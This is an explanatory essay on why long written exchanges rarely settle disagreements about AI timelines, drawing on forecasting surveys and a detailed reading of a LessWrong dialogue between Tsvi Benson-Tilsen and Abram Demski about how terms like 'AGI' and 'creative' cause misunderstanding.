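# Why long written exchanges rarely settle disagreements about AI timelines, and what other formats have achieved

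## What do people disagree about when they disagree about AI timelines?

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or effect. People most often name artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do, though definitions vary. Others ask about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that does almost everything better than humans. Researchers, company leaders and forecasters have argued over the dates for years, mostly in essays, comment threads and written dialogues. Their estimates still range from next year to the second half of the century, and many of these exchanges end with neither side sure what the other believes.

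### Timelines as probability distributions

The word "timeline" suggests a date, but a careful forecaster holds a probability distribution: some chance that the milestone arrives by 2028, a larger chance by 2035, and usually something left over for never. The date people quote is most often the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. A median leaves out a lot. Take four imaginary forecasters at the end of 2026, who all mean the same thing by AGI and give these chances of its arrival:

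| | By 2031 | By 2036 | By 2041 | By 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 45% | 50% | 60% |
| Ben | 5% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Carla | 10% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Dev | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |

People can agree on the median date for AGI but disagree about how likely it is within five years, or the reverse. For example, Ana and Ben both give 2041 as their median. Ana thinks current methods will either produce AGI soon or stall for a long time, while Ben expects steady progress, so her probability of AGI within five years is eight times his. Carla and Dev's medians are twenty years apart, but they give the same probability of AGI within five years.

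AGI by 2031 would favour Ana's view over Ben's by eight to one. Its absence would favour Ben's by about 1.6 to one, since he gave that outcome 95% and she gave it 60%. Neither outcome would help an onlooker choose between Carla's view and Dev's, because they gave AGI by 2031 the same probability.

The mode, the single most likely year, can also differ from the median. Many timeline forecasts have a long tail into the future, so their mode comes before their median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In November 2025 the group added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Dates also depend on which milestone is being forecast. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*,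 the AXRP host asked Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, why the group expected superhuman AI in 2027. Lifland first asked which level the host meant. When the writing began, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 for something like AGI and perhaps 2030 for superintelligence.

Forecasts also carry conditions, which tend to drop off in quotation. A good example is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a survey from April and May 2026. The Institute polls a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events. The median expert put AGI in 2050. But that was the answer to a follow-up question. The Institute had first asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%.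 Supposing that this happens, the experts gave a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying through by 0.8 gives 20%, 40% and 60%, so the plain fifty-fifty point falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough, since it combines the medians of separate answers.)

### The main positions in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has timelines at the short end of the range. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather run on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume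 that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

This was a large move. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the Superhuman AI Researcher at 50% before 2029. The group had already shortened its estimates once this year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is easier than the Superhuman AI Researcher, and is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

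The biggest influence on the November forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR measures what AI systems can do, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it a high level of access. By Lifland and colleagues' account, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%.

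Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR thought much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also offer some simple extrapolations, which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But several of these also rely on Anthropic's own charts or its staff's reports of their own productivity, so they are not very independent of one another.

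The views of researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI and models its progress, are harder to sum up in one date. A 2025 episode of its podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, is titled "Is it 3 years, or 3 decades away?", which suggests how widely views inside one organisation can differ. A July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, argues that progress could stay limited even after AI does all AI research, because millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide the work, coordinate and combine their results. Someone persuaded by this could accept a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still expect superintelligence much later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* follows fifteen forecasters and forecasting groups up to April 2026, and in its chart of medians Kokotajlo comes first and two former Epoch researchers, Tamay Besiroglu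 and Ege Erdil, come last.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", compare AI to electricity or the internet, whose effects spread at the pace that firms, laws and habits change. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, a blog post from around the end of 2024, quotes them as expecting slow progress toward AGI, "on the timescale of decades". By AGI they meant a general system that can automate most economically valuable tasks, and they noted that this bar may keep rising as people move into whatever work is hardest to automate. The quotation predates the AI agents of 2026, but the argument about adoption does not depend on it. Someone who accepts that argument can watch AI pass one test after another without much shortening their estimate of how long AI will take to transform the economy.

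Others think today's methods lack something fundamental. Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that this was close to the industry's mood in autumn 2025: AI would have to become a hundred times more reliable, learn continually on the job, or get some other major redesign before it could do significant jobs. In a March 2025 survey by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, according to a news item (Voss, 2026).

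Both snapshots predate the strongest evidence against the view. Over about two months at the end of 2025, coding agents went from unreliable to useful, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy went from calling them "slop" to describing an "alien tool". In July 2026, Wiblin said he could see no progress on any of the supposed blockers that would explain the change. More data, more computing power and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) seem to have been enough. This weakens the view but doesn't refute it. The gains were largest in cleanly specified software work, where a computer can check the answer. Wiblin also cites METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks a model completes half the time on average, it always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. If a missing idea explains the failures in that last third, more of the same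 training may not fix them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that an AI able to beat the top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. The Institute's experts gave the lower probability even though its definition of AGI requires less ability. The system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also has to be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and the experts answered about six months before METR's report. Those last two differences might account for a few years of the gap but are unlikely to account for most of it.

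Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive have mostly moved earlier. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, notes that machine learning researchers in a large survey gave an estimate of 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the survey used a demanding definition, AI that can accomplish every task better or more cheaply than humans. Answers to such questions change a good deal with the wording.

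Forecasters who expected faster progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In a smaller example, the Institute's own expert panel expected in spring that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes. But a good record over eighteen months is weak evidence about 2040, because people can agree about the near term and still differ by decades on the rest, as Carla and Dev do.

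These differences change what people do. Second Thoughts compares the forecasts of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Tyler Cowen, an economist. In 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI able to build a structure capturing the sun's entire energy output. Cowen guessed that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. Each would find the other's policy proposals baffling. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their forecast that it is urgent to pause or pace frontier development, which makes little sense to someone who expects AI to add half a point to growth. These differences also affect careers and research. A student with Ana's 40% chance of AGI by 2031 has reason to skip a five-year doctorate and work on the safety of current models, while one with Ben's 5% could reasonably choose the doctorate or slow theoretical work.

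### What it would mean to resolve the disagreement

People who hope that a debate will "resolve" all this may be hoping for quite different things.

One is that the two estimates move closer together. This is easy to measure, but people can read too much into it. Ana and Ben already have the same median and still disagree, and a person can move toward a number out of deference, without understanding anything new. People don't move much in any case. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that tops out at ten. Of those who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast.

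Someone can understand the other side's view without changing their own estimate. The usual check for understanding is the Ideological Turing Test, which a person passes by stating the other side's view so that its holders accept it as their own.

The two could also look for the source of their disagreement. A crux is a belief that would change a person's conclusion if it changed. When two people share a crux but hold opposite views of it, they have a double crux, which is also the name of a method for finding one. Epoch's point about dividing up research work may be one. Someone who expects superintelligence soon after automated research would have to push back their date for superintelligence if they accepted the point, but could keep their date for automated research. Because a belief can be a crux for one milestone and not another, two people will have trouble finding a double crux until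 they agree on which milestone they mean.

Finally, they might agree on what evidence would settle the question. That requires operationalisation, which means turning a vague claim into one that a specified observation would prove true or false. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* aims to make Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" testable in this way. In an August 2025 forecasting study, METR (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. When the two groups were asked to suppose that tests showed AI beating human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, their median estimates rose to similar levels, 20.5% and 18%. They agreed that this result would matter, but still thought the acceleration unlikely. They also agreed that above-human scores on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, a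 benchmark of AI research work, would not be very informative, since many already expected AI to reach that level by 2027.

The format of an exchange may affect which of these outcomes people reach. In an asynchronous exchange, such as one by essay, comment or email, replies come hours, days or weeks apart. In a synchronous exchange, people speak or type to each other live. In any format, people rely on grounding, the process of checking that they understand each other well enough to go on. When grounding fails, they may be left with a referential gap, where two people use the same word for different things or one cannot tell what the other means by a word. The most likely example is "AGI". Opponents can also stop trying to win and instead design a study or write a text together, which is called an adversarial collaboration. Members of the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" camps did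 this when they wrote a joint article.

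## What happened when two researchers argued it out in writing?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (July 2025) is a written dialogue of about 20,000 words on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long argued about AI risk. The two were well placed to understand each other, since both have worked on AI alignment (the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people intend), both want all work towards AGI to stop, and they had discussed timelines before. During the exchange Demski cut his probability of AGI by the end of the decade from 50% to about 30%, but at its end Benson-Tilsen still couldn't see how anyone would arrive at 30%.

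### How the dialogue came about

Benson-Tilsen wanted the argument because timelines affect which projects get money and attention. He thinks people trying to reduce existential risk put too much into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years, and too little into slower ones such as enhancing human intelligence. His 2023 essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, gave a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and a median of around 2075, and warned that these numbers were little better than guesses.

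Demski largely agreed with the picture in *AI 2027*, but he had noticed that his timelines depended on whom he had talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo. Benson-Tilsen had told him something like "argue or update", and Demski took this as a chance to find out whether he could defend his current view.

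Benson-Tilsen and Demski had talked occasionally, exchanged emails and held a live video debate that a few other people attended. Benson-Tilsen's recording of the debate is missing the beginning and the last third. He left the call dissatisfied because he still didn't understand what made Demski so confident, so they continued in text. Each posted long messages that quoted and answered the other's. Sometimes a week passed between messages, and late in the dialogue they paused for a few weeks.

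### What each of them argued

Demski began with an argument he called naive. He compared GPT-1, which in 2018 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil, with Claude 3 Opus, which by 2024 wrote roughly like a graduate student. He had said on the call that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen had immediately pointed out that the models learn from human-written text, so stopping there would not be a coincidence. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it. This was the clearest concession on any argument in the dialogue, and Benson-Tilsen had made the objection aloud, not in writing.

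Demski relied instead on the companies' record of changing their methods when the old ones reached their limits. A model that only imitates human text can at best do what people have written a lot about. With ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as a good answer. The reasoning models of September 2024 added training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so a model could learn from whichever chains of reasoning worked. Demski expected more changes of this size, and expected them to come faster as AI took over the laborious parts of research and left researchers free to think. On this view, AI doesn't have to be very creative to set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI speeds up the building of better AI.

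Benson-Tilsen thinks that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about how minds work that nobody has had yet. Evolution found such ideas through an enormous search that tested whole organisms over whole lifetimes. Humans have found only a few. He argued that impressive performance doesn't show that today's models contain the rest, because the models do poorly on truly new problems and need far more data than a person to learn the same thing. His 2023 essay describes a "missing update". When models turned out to write fluently, people rightly concluded that the models were more intelligent than expected, but he thinks they should also have concluded that writing fluently takes less intelligence than they had thought. Since nobody knows how many ideas are missing, he spreads his probability over many decades.

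He granted that AI would speed up the relevant research, but thought it unlikely to do much more than double the pace. Most researchers, he argued, never have one idea of the kind he meant, and giving them ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many. He also doubted that the companies were looking for such ideas. He compared extrapolating from their progress to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicting a horse-drawn carriage that can pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented other kinds of engine.

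Mateusz, who was also on the video call, had raised a different objection. Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming of current models that Benson-Tilsen named, but after a few rounds Demski ought to expect more shortcomings that nobody had named yet. Demski answered that people building more capable AI can retry as often as they like, so they can keep fixing problems as they appear. In the comments, Mateusz replied that this would be fine with unlimited time, but the claim under debate was 60% by 2030. His reply seems logically right to me, since unlimited retries make success likely eventually but not necessarily by 2030.

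### "What do you think you see?"

Benson-Tilsen opened his first reply by saying that he despaired of bridging the gap. He asked how any of this led Demski to 60% within five years, and wrote, "What do you think you see???" He would still have disagreed with an estimate of 15%, but he wouldn't have found it so strange.

Demski thought this was the wrong question, and explained why with an analogy. Two people are squinting at something far away. Alice thinks it is a truck, and Bob thinks it is a grain silo. Alice asks Bob what he thinks he sees, though he has already told her. She would learn more by asking what colour the silo is, or by pointing out where she sees wheels. The original question sounded to Demski like mere disbelief, and he suggested that the two researchers name their cruxes instead.

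He tried to answer it anyway. He saw a long trend of accelerating progress, computers that people can talk to, AI no longer limited to the one task it was built for, and a large share of human effort going into advancing all this. He expected the list to frustrate Benson-Tilsen even more.

Benson-Tilsen found this handful of high-level claims easier to work with than anything before it. He could ask Demski to expand just one claim by "ONE level of detail", then expand one part of the answer, and so on until they reached a crux. He also clarified his earlier questions, explaining that each of Demski's points made some sense by itself, but he couldn't connect them to the 60%. He suspected that Demski was relying on a step that seemed too obvious to Demski to spell out.

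An example came earlier, when Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained language models to about the level of GPT-2 on roughly as much text as a human learns from. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 is much worse than current models and asked what the point was. Demski had cited the result because he once believed that models of this type could not learn even that much from so little text, but he did not explain this in full until two messages later.

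The plan to expand one claim at a time was good, but the two researchers hardly used it. Benson-Tilsen chose the claim that AI had moved beyond narrow systems, and asked what it had to do with general intelligence. Demski's very long reply also covered investment in computing, a chart of AI progress, the training data, the pace of invention in other fields and each step of Benson-Tilsen's own argument. He wrote a few paragraphs on the chosen claim, guessing that Benson-Tilsen thought current models had no "fluid" intelligence, the ability to reason afresh about something unfamiliar. Benson-Tilsen replied that he thought they had a tiny amount, and the two never went on to expand any claim beneath the first.

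Both also answered messages they had not finished reading. Demski posted the truck-and-silo reply with a note that he hadn't read to the end and might need another week. Benson-Tilsen wrote most of his answer before he reached that note. He later posted another long reply, saying that he hadn't finished reading what Demski wrote, "let alone responding".

Demski flagged what he took to be a double crux: whether "the important stuff" is within reach of the models and training data likely to exist soon. This was promising, since Benson-Tilsen had already said that the training data part would be a crux for him. But Benson-Tilsen's next messages covered many other points and didn't explicitly address it. The two would have had trouble using it anyway, because they hadn't established what the important stuff was.

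Benson-Tilsen worked out part of the reason several messages in. When he talked about creativity or new analogies, he had particular episodes in mind, such as his own attempts to think through a hard problem or children coping with a new situation. He wanted Demski to recall similar episodes and ask what made the thinking work. Demski had instead asked what concrete predictions followed and whether someone could build a benchmark for them. Those are reasonable questions about a claim, but Benson-Tilsen had been offering hints about something he couldn't yet describe. He admitted that he should have said this at the start.

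At the end of the same message he complained about the size of the dialogue and "the slowness of the referential corrections". He still didn't really know what Demski thought, and he believed Demski didn't know his views either. He suggested bringing in a moderator or having another live conversation. A few weeks later they carried on in writing without a moderator.

### What they managed to clear up

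Their best exchange grew out of Demski's comparison of AI progress to water rising behind a dam. The water had been under an inch deep for a long time and was now several feet deep, so it seemed reasonable to worry about an overflow. After the break, Benson-Tilsen added a second dam further upstream. Someone had recently opened it, which explained the sudden rise, but it was now fully open and could release no more. He meant that models had improved by absorbing a huge stock of human writing, and could not do that twice. Demski replied that the water already released might burst another dam. Even an AI that could not produce original ideas, he argued, could gather every good idea in the research literature and turn it into working code.

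This took three short passages and left them with a much better disagreement, because Demski no longer had to defend extrapolating from the recent rise and Benson-Tilsen didn't have to explain it away. They could then have asked how much progress is available from combining existing ideas, but they didn't pursue that question very far.

Benson-Tilsen also asked whether Demski's yearly probability of AGI would drop sharply if it hadn't arrived within five years. Demski said it would, because spending on computing can't keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, he expected progress to slow and saw more reason to doubt the whole approach. Benson-Tilsen found this so puzzling that he asked for an explanation fit for an eight-year-old. Demski had Claude Opus 4 draft one about a rocket that is running out of fuel and may also have the wrong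 recipe, then edited it a little and endorsed it. Demski's forecast therefore looked something like Ana's in the earlier table, with AI arriving either soon or much later. Benson-Tilsen now knew the reason but wasn't persuaded. In the comments he still argued that the yearly probability should decline gradually, since nobody can say exactly how long new resources or ideas will take to produce results.

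They made less progress on a disagreement about a single research paper. In his opening message, Demski cited an experiment in which language models inferred facts not stated in their training data. For instance, a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. He took this as a sign of slight creativity. Benson-Tilsen thought it showed only that a model could attach a label to a concept it already had, and later suggested that Demski had skimmed the abstract. Demski said he had talked to the author instead of reading the paper, and asked whether it was a crux. In their closing statements, they were still unsure whether they disagreed about the paper or about the word "creative". They could at least have settled that question by reading the relevant pages together.

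The layout made the exchange harder to follow. By the later messages, the two were quoting replies to replies, and several thousand words on other subjects could separate a point from its answer. Benson-Tilsen ended by complaining about the threading, which he blamed on a lack of good software. Demski wrote "Big Agree" under a full copy of the complaint in his own closing statement.

### How Demski got to 30%

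Demski's estimate changed after he stopped replying point by point. In his last long message he said he wanted to reset and reconsider. By then he had read Benson-Tilsen's 2023 essay and another sceptical essay about AI progress. He also returned to the question, raised in their emails, of where Benson-Tilsen disagreed with *AI 2027*. Benson-Tilsen had declined to read what he called a long fiction piece, but guessed that he would start to disagree at the point where the AI begins having the new ideas that AGI requires.

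Demski then worked through the next few years himself. Major changes in training method had come about once every two years, so he could count on only one or two more before AI assistants would have to be making researchers much more productive. For an intelligence explosion to happen before 2030, either those changes would have to be enough to produce AI capable of major innovation, or making the models bigger would have to do it before the money ran out in about 2028. He wasn't sure that was plausible, and wrote that he was down to "something like 30% as opposed to my earlier 50%".

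This is weak evidence that written debate works, because Demski had said at the start that his timelines follow those of the people he spends time with, and he had just spent weeks arguing with Benson-Tilsen and reading sceptics. He didn't name any one argument that had changed his mind. If he had spent the following month with Kokotajlo, the number might well have gone back up.

The figures are also harder to compare than they look, because the event changes along with the number:

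| Whose estimate | Where it appears | Probability | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's, as Benson-Tilsen reports it | Opening message | About 50% | Fast, unbounded, self-improving general intelligence by 2029 |
| Demski's, as Benson-Tilsen reports it | First reply | 60% | AGI by 2030 |
| Demski's | Last long message | About 30% | An intelligence explosion before 2030 |
| Demski's | Closing statement | 30% | Strongly superhuman AI a few years after mid-2027, if AI can by then search and combine all existing ideas about AI |
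| Benson-Tilsen's | First reply | Under 4% | AGI by 2030 from the work that AI companies are doing now |
| Benson-Tilsen's | Comments | 0.5–1% | AGI by about 2030 |

Demski later listed 60%, 50% and 30% as the numbers he had given during the debate. The 50% and the 60% may both be right, since the higher figure allows an extra year. If so, his estimate fell by twenty percentage points, from 50% to 30%, and comparing 60% with 30% exaggerates the change. As he worded it, the 30% in his closing statement assumes that AI becomes good at finding and combining existing ideas. If he thought that this might not happen, his overall probability by that route would have been below 30%. Whichever figure is used, his estimate was still far above Benson-Tilsen's, which hardly moved.

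Benson-Tilsen closed by summarising Demski's case as he understood it, which was that current models are slightly creative and will become more so, and that AI companies will discover more of the algorithms that general intelligence needs. He said he could not pass an Ideological Turing Test on how this leads to 30% by 2030. A forecast of a few years would require the companies to be both close and working on the right things, and he couldn't reproduce the argument for either. He had said much the same about 60% near the start.

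This was his own judgment, and nobody tested it. Demski partly conceded in his closing statement, saying he might have been distracted by wanting to argue that AI would transform research even if today's models had no creativity. Depending on what "creative" means, it might be impossible for AI to do that without creativity, so his view might depend on today's models having some.

His next argument may be his most direct answer to Benson-Tilsen's question. He argued that AI researchers have plenty of ideas but take a long time to build them. A professor's vision for how to design a mind may take several generations of graduate students thirty years to implement. If AI cuts this to a few weeks, people can try all the untested ideas and learn from the results much sooner. Benson-Tilsen could have asked for more detail, but this was the last argument in the dialogue.

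### What happened in the comments

Readers disagreed about whether the exchange was worth its length. Cole Wyeth, who like Benson-Tilsen doubts short timelines, had not read all of it and thought it began to go in circles. He found Demski more persuasive and thought Benson-Tilsen had missed the best argument against short timelines, which was how badly the models of the time handled practical tasks such as running a vending-machine business. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong page, called the dialogue very long and complex and asked whether it was about the right topic.

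One of the clearest signs of understanding came in this thread. Benson-Tilsen had argued that computers don't just happen to contain the ideas behind general intelligence, any more than a heap of steel just happens to be a bridge. Demski had objected that the same reasoning would make bridges seem a long way off. In the comments, Benson-Tilsen explained that he also meant the builders, who need to understand loads and materials before they can put a bridge together. Demski said that this made more sense. He compared his own view to an architect throwing in so many beams that the pile sticks out of the water and people can drive across it, with no guarantee of safety. He compared Benson-Tilsen's view to trying to build a bridge without even an intuitive grasp of gravity. Benson-Tilsen said that this was closer to what he would guess.

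Demski had described Benson-Tilsen's view, and Benson-Tilsen had accepted the description. That comes close to passing an Ideological Turing Test, at least on one point. It took a few short comments about a single analogy, after 20,000 words in which Benson-Tilsen had kept saying that they didn't understand each other.

So writing wasn't the whole problem. The comments were also written, and after the video call Benson-Tilsen still had the same question that he brought to the text. He had asked it of other people who expected AGI soon, mostly without success. Unlike the main dialogue, the comments were short and mostly about one thing at a time, which may have mattered more than whether the two were typing or talking. But the comments also came last, when Demski had already spent weeks on Benson-Tilsen's arguments, and we can't tell from one pair of people which of these made the difference.

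It is also unclear how far their difficulties would carry over to other pairs. Benson-Tilsen chose an opponent who agreed with him that handling new problems differs from handling familiar ones, which he thought many people with short timelines would deny. Demski was also willing to write down a position and defend it. In *The Bughouse Effect*, an essay published four months later, Benson-Tilsen was still frustrated with allies who treat short timelines as settled, and remarked that there is no easy way to debate a consensus that nobody quite states.

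Another part of the thread concerned the word "confident" in the dialogue's title. Wyeth had said that he was only arguing against high confidence in short timelines, and Demski asked him what number he meant. Demski recalled from their unrecorded conversations that Benson-Tilsen counted anything above 1% by the end of 2030 as high confidence. Benson-Tilsen, whose own estimate was 0.5% or 1%, was astonished and asked whether he had really written that somewhere. Demski said that he had probably misremembered, and apologised. Demski may have attached Benson-Tilsen's estimate to the wrong question, but they couldn't check this as they could have if the remark had been in the written dialogue.

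When asked for his threshold, Benson-Tilsen said that at 10% he would disagree but struggle to find much to discuss. At around 25%, he would expect the two sides to be able to find the source of their disagreement. Wyeth said that "high confidence" meant at least 75%, and couldn't see how anyone could apply it to 1%. Demski pointed out that none of his own figures (60%, 50% and 30%) would then count as high confidence, and asked whether Wyeth was arguing against him at all. Wyeth said he was, because he thought 60% by 2030 was too high.

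## Why do the two sides mean different things by the same words?

The dispute over "high confidence" was easy to diagnose because people could say what percentage they meant. Most words in arguments about AI timelines can't be translated into a number. "AGI", "creative", "agency" and "paradigm" sound like technical terms, but people interpret them through the examples they know best. A reader with other examples in mind may then argue against a claim the writer never made. Each reply makes sense to the person writing it, so the misunderstanding can last through a long exchange.

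### The examples behind a word

In the comments on Benson-Tilsen and Demski's dialogue, Wyeth argued that language models were "really, really bad at agency". He roughly meant doing things as opposed to knowing things, and had in mind models that ran a vending-machine business badly or got stuck in Pokémon. Benson-Tilsen wasn't sure what Wyeth meant but expected to disagree. He said that the chess programs of the 1990s, which beat human players by searching through sequences of moves, already had "enough agency to be very scary". Wyeth replied that agency at chess is different from agency in the real world. Whether AI lacked agency now depended on whether the task was running a business or playing chess, and neither of them had learned much about the other's forecast.

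Another commenter got further by asking Wyeth whether a specific case would count: an AI that often completed messy, week-long software tasks and went back to the person who set them when something was ambiguous. Wyeth said it would, and that realistic tasks of 8 to 16 hours would be enough to change his mind. The two then disagreed about "adversarial robustness", which Wyeth considered part of agency. He meant that a mind must not fool itself with its own bad reasoning. The commenter pointed out that people usually mean something else by the phrase and suggested "robust self-verification", and Wyeth accepted the point.

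The word "paradigm" caused similar trouble in the dialogue. Demski said that if nothing extraordinary had happened by about 2030, this would be some evidence against the deep learning paradigm. Benson-Tilsen asked what the paradigm was supposed to include. He pointed out that any AGI will be a computer program, but someone who knows this still knows very little about how to build one. Demski then defined a paradigm as a collection of concepts, standards and practical know-how, and said the right paradigm for superintelligence would be one that could produce it given reasonable time and talent.

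That helped, but Demski had used "paradigm" for things of very different scope. He called changes in training method, such as learning from human ratings, paradigm shifts, but he also called deep learning a paradigm and machine learning as a whole an "overarching paradigm". The claim that "the current paradigm won't be enough" could easily be true if it refers to a training method and false if it refers to machine learning.

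Benson-Tilsen and Demski used "creative" to describe different achievements. One of Benson-Tilsen's examples was an ordinary child, who mostly works out what a chair is and then learns the word for it. He considered the child to have originated the idea, even though billions of people had it before. Demski distinguished several abilities. He thought models could combine familiar concepts in useful new ways to a limited extent, and expected this to improve as they grew. He was less sure that they could form new concepts while working in an unfamiliar field. He found it even harder to judge whether they had ever really innovated, because people can call almost any innovation obvious in retrospect. He also noted that if "human knowledge" includes only what people have written down, a calculator is creative whenever it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

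So evidence that models are "slightly creative" in one sense may have no bearing on whether they are creative in another. Even if a model becomes very good at combining published methods, that doesn't show it can learn about chairs as a child does.

Asking what someone means doesn't always resolve the misunderstanding, because people also differ about how to answer that question. Benson-Tilsen came to think that many of his conversations failed at the start for this reason. Some listeners assumed they already knew what he meant. Others tried to find out, but by a method he wasn't expecting, as when Demski asked for predictions.

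### What to call today's AI

Partway through the dialogue, Demski proposed using "AGI" for the fairly general AI that already existed in 2025 and "ASI" for the really dangerous, superhuman kind. He offered to use other terms if Benson-Tilsen preferred. Benson-Tilsen called the proposal "very very stupid", because half of their argument was about whether existing systems were generally intelligent. He suggested calling the existing systems "LP25", for the learning programs of 2025.

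Both men thought they were using "general" in its ordinary sense. Demski was comparing language models with older AI, such as chess engines and programs that look for one thing in X-rays. He said that on a line from narrow to general, language models would be very far from all other AI systems. Benson-Tilsen was comparing them with humanity. His 2023 essay defines AGI as something that has very large effects on the world the way humans do, by working out how to work things out, learning a great deal that way, and using the results to make powerful artefacts. A system could perform thousands of tasks without being able to do this.

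The sentence "AGI will arrive by 2030" had already come true by 2025 as Demski uses the term "AGI", but had a probability of about 1% as Benson-Tilsen uses it. They could give those answers even if they agreed about what every existing model can do.

Anyone who uses one of these labels also concedes something. If Benson-Tilsen calls current models AGI, he seems to accept that generality depends on how many tasks a system can perform. "ASI" then sounds like the next point on the same scale, and the only question left is how fast the models will get there. His "LP25" avoids this because it doesn't describe how general the models are. But it also hides the difference that Demski cared about, since a chess program that taught itself to play is a learning program too.

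Demski accepted "LP25" and agreed to avoid "AGI", but he kept "ASI" for the dangerous systems that both men expected later. This was sensible, but "ASI" had already blurred one of their disagreements. Benson-Tilsen had argued that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. Before replying, Demski replaced "general intelligence" with "ASI", which he admitted was "not a totally safe translation". He then agreed with the reworded claim, though he expected the ideas to be easier to find than Benson-Tilsen did. Someone who thinks today's models are already generally intelligent can also believe that superintelligence needs several more ideas, so Demski's agreement didn't show whether he accepted Benson-Tilsen's original claim.

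Other people use "ASI" differently. Thompson (2024), in *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)*, defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average human, and ASI as one that performs at the level of an expert in practically any field. Thompson's ASI is closer to the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, which has to outperform most professionals, than to Demski's ASI. A forum post, *The Three AI Pills*, criticizes people who say "ASI" when they mean an AI that only does all the jobs. People also still disagree about what "AGI" means. In February 2026, a piece in *Nature* argued that existing frontier models qualify as AGI, much as Demski had said.

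### How far wording moves an estimate

Surveys can show how much wording matters, because the people running them can put different questions to random groups from the same population. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report a survey from October 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 gave forecasts for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group of 774 gave forecasts for "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Grace and colleagues combined the answers to find the year by which each milestone had a 50% chance of arriving, and had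 done the same in earlier surveys:

| Year of survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

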